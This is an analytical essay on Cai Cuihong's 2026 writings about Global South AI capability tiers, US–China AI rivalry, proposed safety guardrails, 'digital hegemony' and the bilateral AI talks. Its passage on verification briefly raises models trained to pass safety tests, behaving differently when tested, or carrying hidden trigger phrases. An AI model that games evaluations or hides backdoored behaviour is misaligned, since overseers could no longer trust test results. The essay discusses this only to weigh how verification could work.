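At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Cai released *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report on the position of poorer countries. Cai and Guan argue that differences in AI capability are dividing the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, into new layers. Chinese leaders describe China as part of the Global South, but the report groups it with the United States and the EU as one of the powers whose rules affect everyone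 else.

They identify four asymmetries:

- **Infrastructure.** The United States has more than 4,400 data centers and the whole of Africa about 260. About 93 percent of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 27 percent in low-income ones.
- **Capital and models.** American companies received $285.9 billion of the $344.7 billion in private AI investment worldwide in 2025. Chinese companies received $12.4 billion, though this leaves out state funding.
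- **Regulatory spillover.** Countries adapt to European law, American cloud services and export controls, and Chinese infrastructure and open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download). These don't always fit together.
- **Multilateral influence.** Developing countries have the most say in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions aren't binding, and much less in the bodies that set technical standards.

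Cai was more hopeful in 2019, when she wrote that developing countries could match new products such as smartphones and driverless cars within a year or two, and that this would help to create a multipolar world. The 2026 report accounts for the fact that making the chips and models behind a product is much harder than using it.

Cai and Guan classify countries using a matrix with two axes. The first is capability, rated weak, medium or medium-high based on infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions. The second is "normative orientation", meaning what a government mainly wants from AI governance: development, regional balance, sovereign autonomy, or safety and compliance. From the twelve resulting cells, they select four main types.

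| Type | Capability | Main approach | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Weak to medium | Use AI for farming, health, education and public services | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Rule-balancing | Medium | Keep options open through non-binding regional rules | ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Medium-high | Build national capacity and promote own rules | India, Brazil, UAE, Saudi Arabia |
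| External-embedding | Weak | Adopt rules from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies | Pacific and Caribbean island states |

Rwanda is a fairly clear example of the development-first type. In 2023 it became the first African country to adopt a dedicated AI policy, and it has a $7.5 million agreement with the Gates Foundation for work on health, farming and education. Its capability is harder to classify. It has three data centers and only 32 percent of its people are online, which makes it weak if infrastructure counts most. But it ranks 74th of 195 economies in an index of government readiness for AI, so it may belong in the medium category if institutions matter more.

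Uruguay shows how much this weighting can matter. Cai and Guan class it as external-embedding, though they call it a borderline case. Yet it ranks 55th for readiness, ahead of South Africa (65th) and Mexico (77th), which they class as sovereignty-shaping. Uruguay has only ten data centers and the other two have more than sixty each, but a simple count puts small countries at a disadvantage and doesn't account for the size of the centers. Uruguay has many more data centers per person than Mexico.

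The classification is largely a matter of judgment, although the indicators are measurements. The method calls for at least two or three kinds of hard data but sets no score that separates one capability level from the next. Cai and Guan judge orientation from strategies, draft laws, budgets and partnerships, which can point in different directions. They acknowledge that their capability levels rest "in considerable part on estimation and informed inference", and that they cover about 22 countries and regions out of more than 150 economies. The matrix is useful for asking why two countries want different things, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which of them should receive aid.

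Cai and Guan doubt that the South, however defined, will soon become a "third pole" in AI governance. Its members have very different capabilities, rely on different foreign suppliers and want different rules. Stronger members such as India, Brazil, the UAE and Saudi Arabia can speak for poorer countries but also have their own interests, which again creates a principal–agent problem, here with governments as the agents. Cai and Guan warn that these countries are "not necessarily faithful agents of the South's collective interests".

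They expect looser cooperation on particular issues, such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages. African researchers in the Masakhane network, for example, are already building datasets in many languages. They concede that most cooperation between governments is still at the stage of declarations and working groups.

Cai and Guan nevertheless think that developing countries have some power over the rules. They can present AI governance as a development issue, act through regional organizations, adapt global principles to local conditions or, if they are strong enough, propose their own rules. They also wrote about the South's strategies in "Normative Agency in Latecomer Domains" (2026), in the first issue of the journal launched by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance.

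The July report ends with five proposals. The most ambitious is a fund, supported by development banks, UN agencies and richer Southern countries, that would give each region a shared computing center with at least 10,000 high-end processors. It would also train three to five technical regulators for each of the least developed countries within three years. A new summit on AI capability and development would run alongside the AI safety summits. Neighboring countries would accept one another's test results in areas such as health and farming, and countries with weak institutions would introduce rules in stages, beginning with basic data protection and public procurement.

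The training is probably better value at first than the computing centers. The centers would need a lot of electricity and perhaps chips that the United States restricts. Even a few competent regulators, on the other hand, could stop a government from signing a bad contract.

The remaining proposal is that governments insist on "non-lock-in" clauses in those contracts, which would let them move their data, inspect a system and change suppliers. A small country may struggle to get such terms from a large company, which is a good reason for the joint regional purchasing that Cai and Guan also recommend. They apply the clauses to Chinese projects as well as American and European ones, and they would let the host country's regulators audit the models. Cai claims that China offers an alternative, and Chinese suppliers' acceptance of these terms would be stronger evidence for that than any statement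 of principles.

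## Public positions on US–China AI competition, 2024–2026

Outside academic journals, Cai writes about the US–China contest over AI for two main audiences. She tells foreign readers in China Daily that the two countries should cooperate on safety. In Qiushi, the Communist Party's flagship journal, she tells Chinese officials that American "digital hegemony" harms other countries. These views are consistent, but the charge of hegemony makes cooperation harder.

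### Three stages of US policy

Cai gave her fullest account of American policy in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an August interview with Guancha.cn, a nationalist news site in Shanghai. She said that in Trump's first term the government restricted particular companies and deals. For example, it put Huawei on the Entity List, so suppliers need a license to sell the company American technology.

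The Biden administration tried to control China's access to what it needs to build frontier models. Its 2022 rules covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and in 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. Officials called this approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies, but Cai pointed out that the range of controlled technologies kept growing. The second Trump administration also wants other countries to adopt American AI, from chips and cloud services to models and technical standards.

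Cai's stages are useful but overlap more than she suggested. She said cooperation with allies became important under Biden, but Trump's first administration had already pressed allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks. She also said that Trump's repeal of some Biden-era orders didn't mean he had relaxed the competition. That is mostly right, but he has sometimes eased export controls in exchange for money, as in August 2025, when his administration let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China for 15 percent of the revenue.

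Cai presented the American side as agreeing that China is the main competitor but disagreeing about how to compete. The Defense Department worries about worst cases, she said, while the Commerce Department also has to consider whether controls will make American companies lose markets. Nvidia wants to keep selling weaker chips to China because a ban would encourage Chinese companies to make their own. Anthropic supports strict controls, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposes a ban on Chinese models.

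In *从技术到权力* (From Technology to Power), Cai and Wang Yibo (2026) argued that earlier administrations treated AI as a tool for American development, whereas Trump, in his second term, treats it as part of national power and a display of his own power. Their best example is Anthropic, which objected to the military's use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In March 2026 the Defense Department labeled the company a "supply chain risk". Two months later, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown unusual hacking ability, the New York Times reported that the administration was considering government reviews of new models.

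A simple preference for deregulation explains neither decision. Cai and Wang use "power" to account for both looser and tighter rules, but this explanation may be too broad, since it is hard to think of a policy that would count against it.

### From scarcity to diffusion

Cai told Guancha.cn that the competition is moving from scarcity, which favors whoever has enough chips to train the best model, to diffusion, which favors whoever gets good models to the most users. If a company in Jakarta builds its customer service on a Chinese open-weight model, it keeps its own copy, which American export controls can't take away. Other developers may then write tools for the same model, making it more attractive to the next company. Cai thinks Washington most fears that China will build a worldwide open-source ecosystem of this kind instead of racing to catch up with closed American models.

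Cai's main example was Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its release prompted reports that the Trump administration might restrict or ban Chinese models. Cai said it showed that chip controls had failed to keep Chinese models away from the frontier, though she added that Moonshot itself admits Kimi K3 is behind the best American models. The controls may still have slowed China down, since nobody knows how good the model would have been if Moonshot could have bought any chips it wanted. Cai acknowledged later in the interview that diffusion doesn't end scarcity. A company in Jakarta, for example, needs chips to run its model and will need more as it gains customers.

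In an article on consumer AI for People's Tribune, a People's Daily magazine, Cai (2026) argued that distribution is important because once a model is good enough for ordinary use, further improvement has little effect on which product people choose. Chinese companies can add AI to the shopping, payment and video apps that people already open every day. By December 2025, 602 million people in China were using generative AI.

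This argument is more convincing for chatbots than for programming or scientific research, where customers will pay a lot for a better model. Cai also admitted that the advantage depends partly on the home market. Chinese companies lack equally large platforms abroad, and success with apps does only a little to encourage basic research.

When Guancha.cn asked whether more American pressure might make Chinese AI stronger, Cai said it could, but not automatically. In Cai's view, pressure first raises costs, then encourages companies to find substitutes, and might produce a leap in capability only after a long time. If companies duplicate one another's work or settle for poor substitutes, pressure could make the gap harder to close.

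She saw weaknesses on both sides. The United States builds power plants and grid connections too slowly for its data centers, depends on Taiwan's TSMC to make Nvidia's best chips, and may lose foreign researchers because of uncertain visa policy. Nobody yet knows whether profits will justify the investment. China's most obvious weakness is in advanced chips and the memory, packaging and software that go with them. It also needs more senior specialists, its industrial and medical data follow inconsistent standards, and many of its applications work but aren't yet reliable. Customers abroad also worry about data security.

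Cai uses two figures from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index to show the American lead. In *Shared safety responsibility*, a May 2026 China Daily article, she wrote that US institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese institutions 35. This count depends on what its compilers consider notable, and it weights a modest advance the same as a breakthrough. She also told Guancha.cn that private AI investment was about 23 times as high in the United States as in China, a comparison that leaves out state funding.

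Neither figure measures diffusion. The number of foreign companies that build products on Chinese models would be a better test of her argument.

### Guardrails

Most of the May article is about guardrails, the agreed limits and procedures that Cai hopes will keep AI competition from causing disaster. She argued that AI creates dangers neither country can manage alone. For example, a small group with automated hacking tools could attack a power grid in either country. She also repeated her earlier warning about military miscalculation.

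She proposed three principles. Reciprocity means neither country writes the standards and then inspects the other. Boundaries keep safety work focused on serious risks, so it doesn't become an excuse to restrict ordinary trade and research. Openness gives other countries a role in governance through the UN and similar bodies.

Cai would have the two governments share or discuss:

- classifications of risk and reports of safety incidents
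- methods for evaluating models, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave
- ways to detect deepfakes and trace the origin of content
- early warnings and crisis communication
- red lines for AI in nuclear command, and the protection of critical infrastructure

She would refuse:

- intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters
- one country's test results as an international standard
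- security restrictions that spread to civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of skilled people

In *Widening scope of digital and AI governance*, Cai (August 2026) called for compatible terms, thresholds and procedures for testing large models and classifying severe incidents, as well as "technical verification" for major incidents. To show that the need was growing, she cited the AI Incident Database, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. Better reporting may account for some of the increase.

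### Trust without inspection

It is hard to see how either country could trust the other's safety tests without looking inside the other's models. Suppose a Chinese company reports that its new model won't help anyone attack a power grid. American officials may suspect that the company tested the model too gently or trained it to pass that test. They could check this if they had access to the training data, but Cai would not give them that access.

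Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, so American researchers can download them and run any test, including attempts to remove the safeguards. For closed models, the two countries could agree on a set of tests and let each other's researchers run them through an ordinary account. Reporting incidents requires even less access, because the operators of a power grid usually know when it has failed. Inspection would also have limits, since a company could show auditors one model and keep another, without safeguards, for its government.

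These replies work best for models that are already public. A model may behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, and outside testers may never find the phrase that triggers a hidden behavior. The most worrying systems may also be those a company or an army uses privately. The United States and the Soviet Union could limit missiles in 1972 without inspecting each other's bases because satellites could count the silos, but satellites can't show what a model has learned. Cai's "technical verification" might help, but she proposed it for incidents and didn't explain what it would involve.

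Cai's principle of reciprocity doesn't rule out audits, since each country could inspect the other's models on equal terms. But American companies are unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors, so refusing audits probably suits both sides. Without audits, her guardrails are better for handling accidents than for limiting what either country builds.

Some American officials have a more basic objection. *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (Liang and Hu, 2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as calling China's overtaking the United States in AI the "biggest risk", ahead of safety and job losses. Liang and Hu were criticizing this view in a Chinese state newspaper, but there is a serious argument for it. If losing the lead is the worst outcome, the United States shouldn't accept any safety rule that slows it down more than it slows China. This is a good reason to be careful about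 limits on training models, but not to refuse a crisis line, which wouldn't slow either country down.

### The charge of "digital hegemony"

Cai is much harsher in Qiushi, a journal the Party's Central Committee publishes mainly for officials and others involved in policy. The People's Daily is the Committee's newspaper, and editors at both choose articles that suit the Party's message. Publication in Qiushi therefore shows that the Party finds her argument acceptable, but not that the leadership has taken her advice.

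Her 2026 article is available in English in *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony*, a post in the newsletter Tracking People's Daily. She defines digital hegemony as a few countries using their lead in technology, platforms, data, rules and public narratives to dominate the global order. In her account, American strength in chips and operating systems helps American platforms spread. The platforms collect data, which improves their algorithms and makes customers less likely to leave. Washington then promotes rules that protect this position, such as those allowing data to flow freely across borders.

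Other countries end up with less control over their own networks and a smaller share of the profits. As evidence of American reach, Cai notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google accounted for 63 percent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025.

Cai had written about digital hegemony before. In *'Empire's New Clothes'*, Cai and Yu (2024) discussed US hegemony in what they called the "world digital system". The same year, Cai and Li Yuhua listed digital hegemonism, digital protectionism and digital imperialism among the failings of global digital governance. The term isn't Cai's own, and Chen writes in *Digital Hegemony*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary, that it has been used to criticize the United States since early in the Xi era. Chen adds that the digital rights this criticism defends are those of powerful states, not of individuals or civil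 society.

The dependence Cai describes is real, because a government whose hospitals and tax office run on one American cloud can't easily ignore US sanctions or a price rise. She is less convincing in Qiushi when she simplifies matters by treating American companies and the American state as one actor. Tracking People's Daily makes this criticism and mentions the friction between Washington and companies such as Anthropic and Nvidia. Cai's own work elsewhere supports the criticism. She and Wang Yibo analyzed the Anthropic dispute, and she told Guancha.cn that the government and Silicon Valley depend on each other but have clear conflicts.

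Cai can accuse the United States of hegemony and still want to work with it, just as Cold War rivals negotiated over nuclear weapons. The accusation also helps explain her conditions, since someone who thinks American standards and security reviews maintain American dominance won't want American auditors in Chinese laboratories. In June 2026, People's Daily Online's *AI for Good* also called for joint work on AI and warned against digital hegemony, so Cai's position is close to the official one.

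But if safety rules can be a tool of dominance, Chinese officials have a reason to distrust any American safety proposal, even a good one. In Qiushi, Cai complained that AI safety gets priority while developing countries struggle to get their demands for a say in the rules onto the agenda, yet in China Daily, safety is the main thing she wants Washington and Beijing to work on.

Her August article partly reconciles these views. Cai writes that digital sovereignty includes a country's freedom to choose its own technology, but that this freedom means little without infrastructure. 5G covers 84 percent of people in high-income countries and 4 percent in low-income ones. She asks China and the United States to help poorer countries build networks and emergency-response systems without demanding political loyalty or exclusive contracts in return. A country could then adopt safety rules without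 choosing a side.

### The 2026 talks

The two governments have since moved toward some of what Cai proposed. They held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and Trump and Xi agreed to resume such talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, reported plans for a mid-September meeting that would be the first on AI safety since Trump returned to office. Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after a summit that month.

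Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026) reported that by November 2 the governments had turned the talks into a formal mechanism, with a first round possible that month. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reported that Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement included this.

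The incident channel most closely matches Cai's proposals. She had also told Guancha.cn that the two countries should affirm human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi had already done so in November 2024, and the agreement Bessent described would also cover other military decisions. Her proposals for common testing methods and joint help for poorer countries have no clear counterpart in these announcements.

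Other Chinese scholars were making similar proposals, so none of this shows that officials followed her advice. In May her colleague Zhao (2026) recommended a gradual and "modular" dialogue in *China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition*. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security since October 2019.

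Two scholars at the Tsinghua center were more specific than Cai about how a channel should work. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao said the governments should decide which departments are responsible and which incidents require notification. Zhou Bo wanted clear conditions for making contact in a crisis. Without such rules, officials could lose hours deciding whether an incident was serious enough to report.

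Zhang Yue, who wrote the Yicai Global article, asked how the two countries would tell whether a cyberattack by an autonomous system was a malfunction, a crime or an act of state. Part of the answer may be in the logs of the company that runs the system. Cai's refusals cover weights, training data and engineering parameters but not logs, so her "technical verification" could start with those logs.
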